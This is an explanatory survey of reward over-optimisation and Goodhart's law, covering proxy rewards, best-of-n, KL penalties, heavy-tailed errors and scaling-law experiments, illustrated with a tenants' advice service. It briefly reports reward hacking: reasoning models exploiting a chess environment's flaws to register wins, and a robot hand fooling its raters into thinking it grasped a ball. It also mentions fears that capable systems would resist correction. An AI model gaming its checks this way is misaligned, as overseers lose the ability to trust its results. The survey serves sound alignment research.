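# Over-optimisation of proxy rewards when checking and asking are costly

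## The proxy, the real preference and the cost of checking

A proxy reward is an easily computed score that designers give an AI system to maximise in place of what people want from it. They use one because finding out what people want for each output takes time, money or attention. The true reward is how good an outcome is by the standards of the people the system serves. The two rewards usually rise together at first, but if the system searches hard enough for a high score, the proxy reward can keep rising while the true reward falls. Over-optimisation is the range in which that happens.

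A tenants' advice service might use an assistant built on a language model to draft replies to letters. A housing lawyer needs twenty minutes to judge each draft, because she has to read the tenancy contract and look up the deadlines. If the assistant writes a thousand drafts in an afternoon, the lawyer needs 333 hours to judge them, which is more than eight working weeks. The service therefore lets a scoring model choose, since it can rate thousands of drafts at almost no cost. The score it gives a draft, say 8.7 out of 10, is the proxy reward. The true reward is how much the letter helps the tenant. A courteous, well-organised draft could score 8.7 but give the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction, and the tenant could lose their home as a result.

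OpenAI describes being in the same position. People have to check carefully whether a response is helpful or a claim is accurate, so the company trains a model to predict their preferences and optimises the predictions. Careful checking is slow. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts compared finished pieces of work on professional tasks from 44 occupations, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The paper's automated grader was far cheaper and agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. These rates are close, but agreement on ordinary work is weak evidence that the grader would agree with experts on drafts that a search has picked out for their high scores.

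### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply as a step towards controlling inflation. Each bank tended to pick the measure of money that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and income had broken down, and the worst breakdowns were in the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart recalls in his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart’s law* (2018) that this prompted him to remark, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He meant the remark as a joke and had little analysis behind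 it.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its usual wording, when she wrote in 1997 about examination results and audit in British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, quotes it: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Neither wording specifies whether further optimisation is merely useless or does harm. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, include both possibilities by calling it "ineffective or harmful". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it does damage. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use "over-optimisation" only for the damaging case, where more proxy reward strictly lowers the true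 reward.

### Fitting a reward model and optimising against it

The scoring model in the advice service is a reward model, which designers train on human judgements to predict which outputs people prefer. The lawyer reads two drafts of a reply to the same letter and marks the better one. Designers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one draft to another is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the first draft's score minus the second's. Equal scores give even odds, a lead of one point gives a 73% chance and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the lawyer's recorded choices as probable as possible. The model can then score drafts that nobody has read, and the designer searches for outputs it scores highly, with no further human judgement unless somebody arranges more comparisons.

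The simplest way to search is best-of-n, which draws *n* candidate outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With *n* = 4, the assistant writes four replies to a letter and the service sends the top-scoring one. Patwardhan and colleagues used this method with *n* = 4 as part of an effort to improve results from GPT-5, a leading model at the time, with a second copy of GPT-5 as the judge. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the assistant itself, so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring replies.

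Optimisation pressure is how hard the system searches for a high proxy reward. For best-of-n, the number of candidates is a natural measure: four drafts per letter is light pressure and four thousand is heavy. Reinforcement learning has no such count, so researchers use KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised system's outputs have moved from the starting system's and is zero if the system has not changed. It is the average, over outputs the optimised system produces, of the natural logarithm of each output's probability under the optimised system divided by its probability under the starting system. Suppose half of the assistant's drafts originally opened with a plain-English summary, and after training 90% do. Counting only that feature, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

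For best-of-n, OpenAI gives the divergence as ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* and treats this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, like the drafts with and without a summary. If the scoring model always rates the summary higher, best-of-4 sends a draft without one only when all four drafts lack it, which happens one time in sixteen. The true divergence is then about 0.46 nats, but the formula gives 0.64. As *n* grows, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, while the formula rises without limit. For long texts, where the same draft rarely appears twice, the formula is close as long as *n* is not too large.

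Best-of-n applies optimisation pressure slowly because the divergence grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. OpenAI estimates that reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 candidates. Designers who train with reinforcement learning can reach the same divergence with much less computation, and they often cap it as a safeguard.

### Over-optimisation and ordinary error

Every reward model makes mistakes, but most are ordinary errors, which don't become more common when the service searches through more drafts. Suppose 2% of the assistant's drafts contain a misspelt street name and spelling doesn't affect a draft's score. Then 2% of the letters sent will have the mistake, whether the service picks each letter from one draft or from a thousand.

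Suppose one draft in a thousand cites a court ruling that does not exist, and the scoring model rates such drafts above all others. If the service sends the first draft it gets, one tenant in a thousand receives an invented ruling. With best-of-16 the share is 1.6%, and with best-of-1,000 it is 63%, although the scoring model is the same in all three cases. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes this as optimisation amplifying slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want.

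The search may also have found clearer and better-argued letters along the way, which is why the true reward often rises before it falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates this effect exactly in a model with a handful of possible outputs. The average true reward starts at 0.31, rises to about 0.68 as selection gets stronger, and then falls towards 0.10 as selection concentrates on a single poor output that was rare to begin with and that the proxy overrates.

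### Checking a draft and asking a question

Verification means finding out the true reward of an output or action that already exists, as when the lawyer spends twenty minutes checking a draft or someone runs a program to see whether it works. The assistant asks a clarifying question before it acts, to learn what the person wants. A tenant who writes about a broken boiler may want the repair, a rent reduction or a way out of the contract, and one question settles which. If the assistant doesn't ask and drafts a competent letter demanding a repair, the lawyer checking it may never learn that the tenant wanted to leave.

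A verifier is the program, model or person that does the scoring. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a good one: its acceptances must track the truth, running it must take far less effort than producing a candidate, and a system trained against it must not be able to systematically win approval for false claims. According to the paper, such verifiers exist only where formal rules decide the matter, as with proof checkers, running code and games. Under enough optimisation pressure, human raters also fail the last condition. The lawyer is therefore a much better guide than the scoring model, but still not the true reward. To measure over-optimisation anyway, researchers fix a "gold" score and treat it as the truth. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold score and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its preferences.

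Leaving the assistant to guess can also make its work worse. Patwardhan and colleagues cut their task descriptions to 42% of the original length on average, removing hints about where to find data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened versions, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The tasks were one-shot, so it could not ask.

### Where the cost sits

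"Checking is expensive" can mean several things, and each affects the system differently.

A budget limits how many judgements the designer can buy. If the advice service pays for 3,000 comparisons, each requiring a lawyer to spend forty minutes on two drafts, the work takes 2,000 hours, or roughly one lawyer's working year. Aouad and colleagues used up to 300,000 comparisons, which would take one lawyer a century at the same rate, but was feasible because a model supplied the answers. This kind of budget determines how good the reward model is before the search begins, but gives the finished assistant no incentive to check more or less often.

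The real cost is the time, money or attention that a particular check or answer takes from a person. For the lawyer it is twenty minutes per draft, and for the tenant it may be two minutes and some irritation. This cost can cancel out most of what automation saves. In the GDPval tasks, an expert needed on average 404 minutes to do the work, worth $361, and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt for the first time, worth $86. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the expert, counting only the bill for running the model. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that it is only 1.18 times cheaper if the expert reviews one attempt and redoes the job whenever that attempt falls short.

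A charge is an amount the designer subtracts from the agent's own score for each check or question, and it may differ from the real cost. If the charge is zero, an assistant loses nothing by sending the lawyer every draft, however trivial. If the charge is very high, the assistant never consults the lawyer, even when an eviction depends on the answer. If the charge equals the real cost, the assistant faces the same trade-off as the service, provided that it can estimate what a check would gain.

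### The gap and net value

The service can use two quantities to judge how well its assistant is doing. The gap is the true reward lost compared with an equally able agent that knew what people wanted, before subtracting the cost of checks and questions. It excludes losses due to limited skill. If a first-rate lawyer could write letters worth 120 points to a tenant, and the assistant could manage 100 with full knowledge of what the tenant wanted, the missing 20 points are not part of the gap. Net value is the true reward minus the real costs of checks and questions.

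Suppose the assistant earns 90 points per letter when it never consults the lawyer, and 97 when the lawyer checks every draft. The gap is 10 points without checks and 3 with them. Suppose also that the twenty minutes the lawyer spends on each check are worth 12 points. Net value is then 90 without checks and 85 with them, so the policy with the larger gap has the higher net value. Checking would have the higher net value if the lawyer's time were worth less than 7 points per check, the amount a check adds to the average letter. Decision theorists call that amount the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it.

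These are averages, and an average gap of 10 points could mean that every letter is slightly worse or that one tenant in ten gets nothing of value. The savings Patwardhan and colleagues report have the same weakness, as they acknowledge, because the calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts who reviewed GPT-5's failures rated about 3% of them catastrophic.

The charge is not part of the gap or of net value, and it affects them only by changing what the assistant does. Suppose the assistant faces no charge for checks and sends every draft to the lawyer. A charge of 12 points will stop it, since a check gains only 7. The gap then widens from 3 points to 10, while net value rises from 85 to 90. Whether charging for checks brings an AI system closer to what people want therefore depends on whether closeness is measured by the gap or by net value.

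## Why optimising a proxy harder can lower the real reward

Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms, which Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart. The regressional kind is always present. It makes the real gains from optimisation smaller than the measured gains, but it does not lower the true reward by itself.

### Regressional Goodhart

A service that selects drafts for high scores selects partly for quality and partly for errors that raised the scores. A letter that scores 9.5 is probably good, but its score is probably also higher than its quality warrants. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the score equals the true value plus normally distributed noise, and they conclude that this effect occurs with every inexact measure.

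If scores and true values follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, best-of-n gives the service a fraction *r* of the gain it would get by ranking drafts by true value. With both scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a draft's true value is *r* times its score, plus a remainder that has mean zero and is independent of the score. Best-of-n uses only the scores, so the remainder still averages zero among the winning drafts. If the winner's expected score is *m*, its expected true value is therefore *rm*, compared with *m* if the drafts were ranked by true value.

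The expected top score *m* is 1.03 for four candidates and 3.24 for a thousand. With a correlation *r* of 0.6, the expected true value is 0.62 for the top scorer of four and 1.94 for the top scorer of a thousand. As long as *r* is positive, adding candidates raises the expected true value, because *m* grows with *n*. But an assistant that knew what people wanted would gain even more from the extra candidates, so the shortfall from using the proxy grows from 0.41 to 1.30 standard deviations. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), likewise find only a very weak Goodhart's law when the error is normal.

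If quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best-scoring of a thousand drafts is on average 4.6 points above the mean by its score but only 2.3 by its true value, so anyone who takes the score at face value will be disappointed. Halving every score's distance from the mean corrects the overestimate but doesn't change the ranking. Demski and Garrabrant give a case where a correction also improves the choice. True values have a standard deviation of 1, and each measurement is off by exactly 10, upwards or downwards with equal odds. A reading of 10.5 almost certainly comes from a true value of 0.5, and a reading of −8 from a true value of 2. The lower reading therefore almost certainly belongs to the better option, but recognising this requires knowing how the errors behave.

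### Extremal Goodhart

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to outputs unlike those on which people saw the proxy and the goal agree. One cause is a model that is too simple to be accurate outside the range of its data. Suppose a letter of *L* pages is worth 6*L* − *L*² points to the tenant, so that its value peaks at three pages and falls to zero at six. The lawyer has compared only letters between half a page and a page and a half long. Over that range the straight line 4*L* + 1 is within a quarter of a point of the true value, and a scoring model might well learn it. A search for high scores then leads to longer letters. At three pages the score is 13 and the true value is 9, which is more than the 5 points a one-page letter is worth. At six pages the score is 25 and the true value is zero.

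The relationship between the proxy and the real reward can also change. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they were built for. Knowing exactly how a gauge behaves in ordinary weather would not help anyone interpret its readings in a hurricane.

Regressional error affects scores at every level, so a modest sample reveals it. Extremal error may be invisible under light optimisation and then appear suddenly, which is why Demski and Garrabrant consider it especially frightening. They discuss a partial remedy called quantilisation, in which the system picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted set of options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Suppose the scoring model overrates the assistant's ordinary drafts by 0.05 points on average. A random pick from the top 10% is then overrated by at most 0.5 points on average, and one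 from the top 1% by at most 5, because in the worst case the drafts that remain account for all the overrating. Designers must still find a set of options they can trust, and a stricter cut-off may seem to improve results until it suddenly fails.

### Causal Goodhart

Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Umbrellas predict rain well, but only because people take them out when the sky is dark.

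Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe a version for language models. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality. Optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better. If the advice service picks the longest of the drafts the assistant would have written anyway, it will tend to get informative ones. But if training teaches the assistant to pad its letters, length is no longer a sign of quality. This can happen at ordinary lengths, whereas extremal Goodhart needs unusual outputs.

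Causal Goodhart doesn't require ignorance either. In Manheim and Garrabrant's windmill example, a planner with a correct model of wind speeds can still go wrong by building so many windmills in one place that they slow the wind.

### Adversarial Goodhart

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goal. Suppose a commercial law firm contributes template letters to the advice service and wants the templates in use to advertise its paid work. The firm knows that the scoring model overrates letters that cite many statutes, so it puts its advertisement only in templates that do this. The advertisement is unrelated to a template's usefulness, but it will be common among the templates the service selects for high scores.

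Incentives can produce the same result. According to a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as doubtful history, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

The second agent may be the AI system under training. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their 2022 experiments because the models were not capable enough, and they warned that their results might not extend to stronger ones. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites a later experiment in which researchers told reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to beat a chess engine. Once the models inferred that they could not win by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win.

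Demski and Garrabrant expect the regressional mechanism to appear first as optimisation increases, followed by the causal, extremal and adversarial ones. A developer who has dealt with one may not yet have optimised hard enough to meet the next. The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful and that Goodhart's original remark doesn't seem to be about regressional error. The second objection has some force, since regressional error alone leaves the proxy useful at every level of optimisation.

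### Errors with heavy tails

The formula for regressional Goodhart assumed normally distributed errors, and other distributions can give very different results. Suppose the drafts' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scoring model is exactly right except for a fault that affects one draft in a thousand, regardless of its true value. In one version of this example, every fault adds exactly 10 points to the score. In the other, a fault adds at least 10 points, and the chance that it adds more than *x* is (10/*x*)² for *x* ≥ 10. The table gives the average true value of the drafts that reach a given minimum score in each version.

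| Minimum score | True value if every fault adds 10 | True value if faults can be any size above 10 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 2.37 | 0.16 |

Raising the minimum score helps at first, but at a minimum of 4, 97% of the drafts that pass are faulty, and their quality is close to that of a draft picked at random. If every fault adds exactly 10 to the score, raising the minimum further helps again, because only a good letter with a fault can reach 12. If faults can be any size, drafts reach 12 much more often by having a larger fault than by being a better letter. At a minimum of 100, the average true value is down to 0.02.

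Faults of unlimited size give the error a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve falls. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this undoes the benefit of selection under certain conditions. The score is *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true reward and *X* is an error independent of it. *V* must have a finite mean, and *X* must be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail. The tail of *V* must also be sufficiently thinner than that of *X*: for some *p* greater than 1, *t*^*p* × P(*V* > *t*) / P(*X* > *t*) must go to zero as *t* grows. The average true reward of outputs that score above *t* then returns to its level without selection as *t* increases. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, that average grows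 without bound. The fixed faults in the table meet this second condition, so more selection can do harm over a long range even when the average eventually grows without bound.

Kwa and colleagues call the true reward's return to its starting level "catastrophic Goodhart". If the error is independent of the true reward, selecting outputs above a threshold cannot push the average true reward below that level. A better draft always has at least as good a chance of passing as a worse one, so the drafts that pass are on average no worse than the rest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong Goodhart's law describes the decline from the peak, where true reward and score are negatively correlated among the top scores.

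A cap on KL divergence does not limit the expected score when the score has a heavy tail. Suppose one output in *t*² scores above *t*, so the system normally produces an output scoring above 10,000 once in a hundred million attempts. Raising that frequency to once in a thousand increases the expected score by at least 10 points, with a divergence of only about 0.01 nats. Producing outputs that score above a million once in a hundred thousand attempts gives the same increase for 0.00015 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, some policy has an arbitrarily high expected score and an arbitrarily small divergence. They do not prove that training would find such a policy. They think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing, in which case the true reward could grow too.

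One test for heavy tails sampled scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the results looked roughly normal, though one set, from random strings given to the larger model, was ambiguous. A second test searched for strings that the larger model overrated. The best string found was so improbable that a chatbot using it 1% of the time would diverge from its original behaviour by 13.35 nats, for a gain in average score of less than 0.03. These results are some reassurance about small reward models of that period, but light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too.

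The favourable theorem also assumes that errors are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models probably violate this assumption. Suppose a scoring model's errors have a standard deviation of 2 for ordinary drafts (true values between −1 and 1), and it makes no errors on other drafts. This model is more accurate than one that makes such errors on every draft, yet strong selection gives worse results with it. An ordinary draft with a huge error is far more common than an outstanding draft, so the average true value of the selected drafts approaches 1, whereas it would grow without limit if the model made the same errors on every draft.

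When the proxy's error depends on the true reward, optimising the proxy can also push the true reward below its starting value. For example, a draft that cites an invented court ruling scores highly because of that citation, which is also what makes it harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, therefore drop the assumption of independence. Maier and colleagues conclude from this work and El-Mhamdi and Hoang's that the outcome depends mainly on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail. They describe a worst case in which the expected true reward falls without limit. The threshold argument rules this out for independent errors when the average true reward is finite, so the fall must come from errors that are larger where outcomes are worse.

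### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail because it leaves out some of what people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with *L* attributes. People want more of each attribute, but all draw on shared resources, and each has a minimum level. The agent maximises a proxy that depends on fewer than *L* attributes. If it settles in a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minum there. Otherwise the agent could lower one of them a little further and use the freed resources to raise its proxy score.

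Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy because the others are harder to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, no attribute can fall below zero, and the system shifts resources evenly.

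| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The agent gains the first few points of revenue with little loss elsewhere, and true utility rises. At the end, it gives up one point each of diversity and well-being to gain 0.07 points each of revenue and engagement.

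The main theorem gives a condition under which this must happen. For each level of utility, there is a set of all the states that the resources allow and that are at least that good. If every such set is closed and bounded, then optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually takes true utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is because a closed and bounded set contains a state with the highest proxy value in that set. From that state, the agent can raise the proxy value further by sacrificing more of an omitted attribute, which takes it out of the set. The result does not depend on how the agent searches. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse. If the set for some level is not closed and bounded, then some incomplete proxy exists that the agent can push to its maximum while true utility keeps returning to that level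 or above.

The model assumes that every improvement uses up resources, but some don't. Rewriting a muddled letter, for example, can make it clearer, shorter and more accurate at once. The theorem applies after an agent has used up such opportunities, and systems under light optimisation may be far from that point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then consider two remedies. The first requires the agent to leave every attribute the proxy omits unchanged, so that each gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. In the recommendation example, this would prevent any improvement, because keeping diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no resources for more revenue or engagement. The designers would also have to protect attributes they may not have thought of.

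The other remedy is to let people change the proxy as the agent works. This doesn't help if the agent can be arbitrarily wasteful, because it might destroy an omitted attribute for a negligible gain. The only safe instruction in that case is to switch it off at once. But if whatever the agent takes from the omitted attributes goes to those in the proxy, people can choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on them. Near the current state, every increase in such a proxy raises true utility. At the start of the recommendation example, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.5, and diversity and well-being 0.07. All four sensitivities reach 0.1 when each attribute stands at 5, where true utility is at its maximum of 20. Someone who rechecked the sensitivities often enough would stop there.

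The guarantee holds only if people check often enough relative to how fast the agent changes the world. Combining both remedies works even better. The process converges to the best feasible state if the proxy at each step contains the most and least sensitive attributes and the agent leaves the others unchanged. None of these results accounts for the resources that checking requires, even though a person must repeatedly observe all the attributes, including those that were impractical to measure in the first place.

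### How rarely a proxy is unhackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising it never lowers the true reward, even if it misses some improvements. The paper proves that, if the system may choose its actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

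The requirement is so strict because an assistant can choose at random, which makes its expected reward a weighted average. Suppose a poor, a middling and a good draft have true values of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the proxy scores them 0, 0.9 and 1, which is the right order. An assistant that always sends the middling draft has an expected proxy reward of 0.9 and an expected true reward of 0.5. An assistant that sends the good draft 60% of the time and the poor one 40% of the time has an expected reward of 0.6 on both measures. The proxy therefore ranks the first assistant higher, although its expected true reward is lower. To rule out every such reversal, the proxy must get the relative distances between drafts right as well as their order.

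Skalse and co-authors show that if the system can choose among only a finite number of policies, there are always unhackable proxies that are neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. A proxy also counts as hackable if only one possible change raises it and lowers the true reward. In the example, an agent that maximised the proxy completely would always send the good draft, which is what everybody wants. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of safety, but designers still have to work out whether their own system will come across a harmful change.

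### An example with three outputs

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which a language model has three possible answers to a prompt. Two common answers, each given 49% of the time, have true values of 0.9 and 0.6. The third, given 2% of the time, has a true value of 0.4. The proxy is 60% true value and 40% an irrelevant feature on which the rare answer does very well, so the answers' proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively. Before optimisation the proxy looks excellent, because its correlation with the true value is 0.88.

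At its optimum, reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence gives each answer a new probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(proxy/temperature), where the temperature is the weight on the penalty. A lower temperature means more optimisation pressure. Gans gives the true value at the start and in the limit, and the formula covers the steps in between.

| Temperature | Share of the rare answer | KL divergence (nats) | Expected proxy | Expected true value |
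|---|---|---|---|---|
| no optimisation | 2% | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.60 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.02 | 10% | 0.70 | 0.622 | 0.850 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| towards 0 | 100% | 3.91 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Light optimisation moves probability from the 0.6 answer to the 0.9 answer, because the proxy ranks these two correctly. By a temperature of 0.02 the 0.6 answer has almost disappeared, so the only way left to raise the proxy is to replace the best answer with the worst, which scores 0.02 higher on the proxy. Lowering the temperature from 0.035 to 0.005 raises the expected proxy by only 0.015 but lowers the expected true value by 0.307.

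With best-of-n, the expected true value similarly falls from 0.84 for the best of four answers to 0.76 for the best of sixteen and 0.47 for the best of a hundred, when the rare answer appears among the candidates 87% of the time. The regressional formula with a correlation of 0.88 would have implied steady gains. It fails because the correlation comes almost entirely from the two common answers. This is a small example of extremal Goodhart, and it doesn't depend on an infinite tail, since every score lies between 0 and 1.

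### When a proxy does no harm

Many proxies work well enough. Gans proves that if the proxy equals the true value and the aim stays fixed, reinforcement learning never lowers expected welfare at any temperature. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth starts from the view that proxies are useful. Neth grants that test scores and step counts distort what people value in education and health, but argues that distortion alone does not make a proxy bad overall. That leaves the question of when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

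Optimising a proxy that omits something of value does not always lower true utility. In one of Neth's examples, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, *x* + *y* can be at most 5, and the proxy is *y* alone. Maximising the proxy reduces *x* to its minimum, but each unit of *x* given up allows one more unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much, so the proxy and true utility reach their maximum at the same point.

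Neth accepts Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's mathematics but thinks that their condition, the closed and bounded set, picks out the wrong cases. Neth argues that the condition is too weak to guarantee harm, because an omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. In Neth's example, happiness *x* and beauty *y* cannot go below zero, true utility is *x* + *y*, and limited resources keep 2^*x* + 2^*y* at or below 20. The proxy is happiness alone, and maximising it leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, whatever the starting point. People who began with 3 units of each are worse off, since their utility drops from 6 to 4.25, while people who began with 2 of each gain slightly, from 4 to 4.25.

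The condition is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If we compress true utility in the happiness example into a scale from 0 to 1 without reordering any states, the condition no longer holds. The agent still ends up in the same corner, and people who began with 3 units of each still dislike that outcome.

Neth instead considers the best feasible states, in which the omitted features are not all at their minimum. An agent that drives them all to their minimum therefore misses the best outcome, though the loss may be mild or severe. Whether people also end up worse off than they began depends on where they started and how far the agent went.

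Maier and colleagues think that designers of general-purpose AI should expect the strong form of Goodhart's law by default. They argue that a proxy leaves many aspects of human preferences unconstrained, and that errors can grow along any of them. Since nobody can write down the true reward, nobody can find in advance the point where further optimisation starts to lower it, so they want a limit on optimisation set on principle. But ignorance about the tail of the errors is not evidence that the tail is heavy, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the version of the problem they study. The three-output example shows that it does not prevent other versions.

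Designers can also look for the point where further optimisation starts to lower the real reward, by pausing at intervals and having people judge a sample of the outputs. Optimisation makes the flaws it exploits more common, and so easier to find. In Gans's example, a sample of twenty answers has a 33% chance of including the bad one before optimisation and a more than 99% chance at a temperature of 0.01, where the expected true value is still higher than at the start. Maier and colleagues' argument is strongest where such checks come too late, because they fear that sufficiently capable systems would resist correction.

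## Experiments where the true reward can be measured

A rising proxy reward does not show whether the outputs are getting better or worse, and checking them takes a lot of effort. Researchers who study over-optimisation therefore build settings in which they know the true reward, or a stand-in for it, and do not train on it.

### A large model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how far they could optimise a language model against a reward model before the true reward fell. Human judgements would have cost too much, because the differences are small and fitting a curve takes many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This gold model chose between pairs of answers to everyday instructions, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on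 its choices. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

The gold score rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and the gold score starts at zero, two formulas fit the results:

- best-of-n: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*)

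In the best-of-n formula, α is how steeply the gold score climbs at first, and β is how strongly the curve bends back down. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that *d*, or four times the divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the score peaks at 4 nats, or about 150 candidates, and the whole gain is gone by 16 nats, or about 24 million candidates. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, and the gain lasts until the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

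Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates (about 6 nats), and it then successfully predicted the gold score for up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, the only one of the two scores that a designer without a gold model can see.

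Larger proxies were harder to over-optimise. With 90,000 comparisons for training, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. Aouad and colleagues point out that the experiments did not produce an explicit law for the number of comparisons.

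The size of the language model being optimised mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller one, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

Gao and colleagues also tested a penalty on KL divergence. At any given divergence, the penalty left the gold score unchanged but made the proxy score overstate it by more. Training settled at a lower divergence with the penalty, much as it would have if stopped early. They warn that the penalty's effect may depend heavily on their training settings.

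Gao and colleagues' formula also gives a rough estimate of how much true reward designers would gain by collecting new human judgements during training. Suppose they split a run that covers a distance *d* into *k* equal rounds and train a new proxy on fresh judgements before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round adds (*d*/*k*)(α − β ln(*d*/*k*)) to the true reward, and the total exceeds that of a single run by β*d* ln *k*. With four rounds, the gain would be 1.39β*d*. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

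*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curve to methods that train a language model on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the divergence, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about as well as the formula. The evidence for a rise and fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular formula.

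### What a gold model leaves out

The gold model in these experiments was itself a reward model trained on human choices. Gao and colleagues therefore measured how far a proxy drifts from the gold model, but not how well the gold model reflects what people want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If behaviour like this fools the people giving feedback, a gold model trained on their choices will reward it too, so its score won't reveal the problem.

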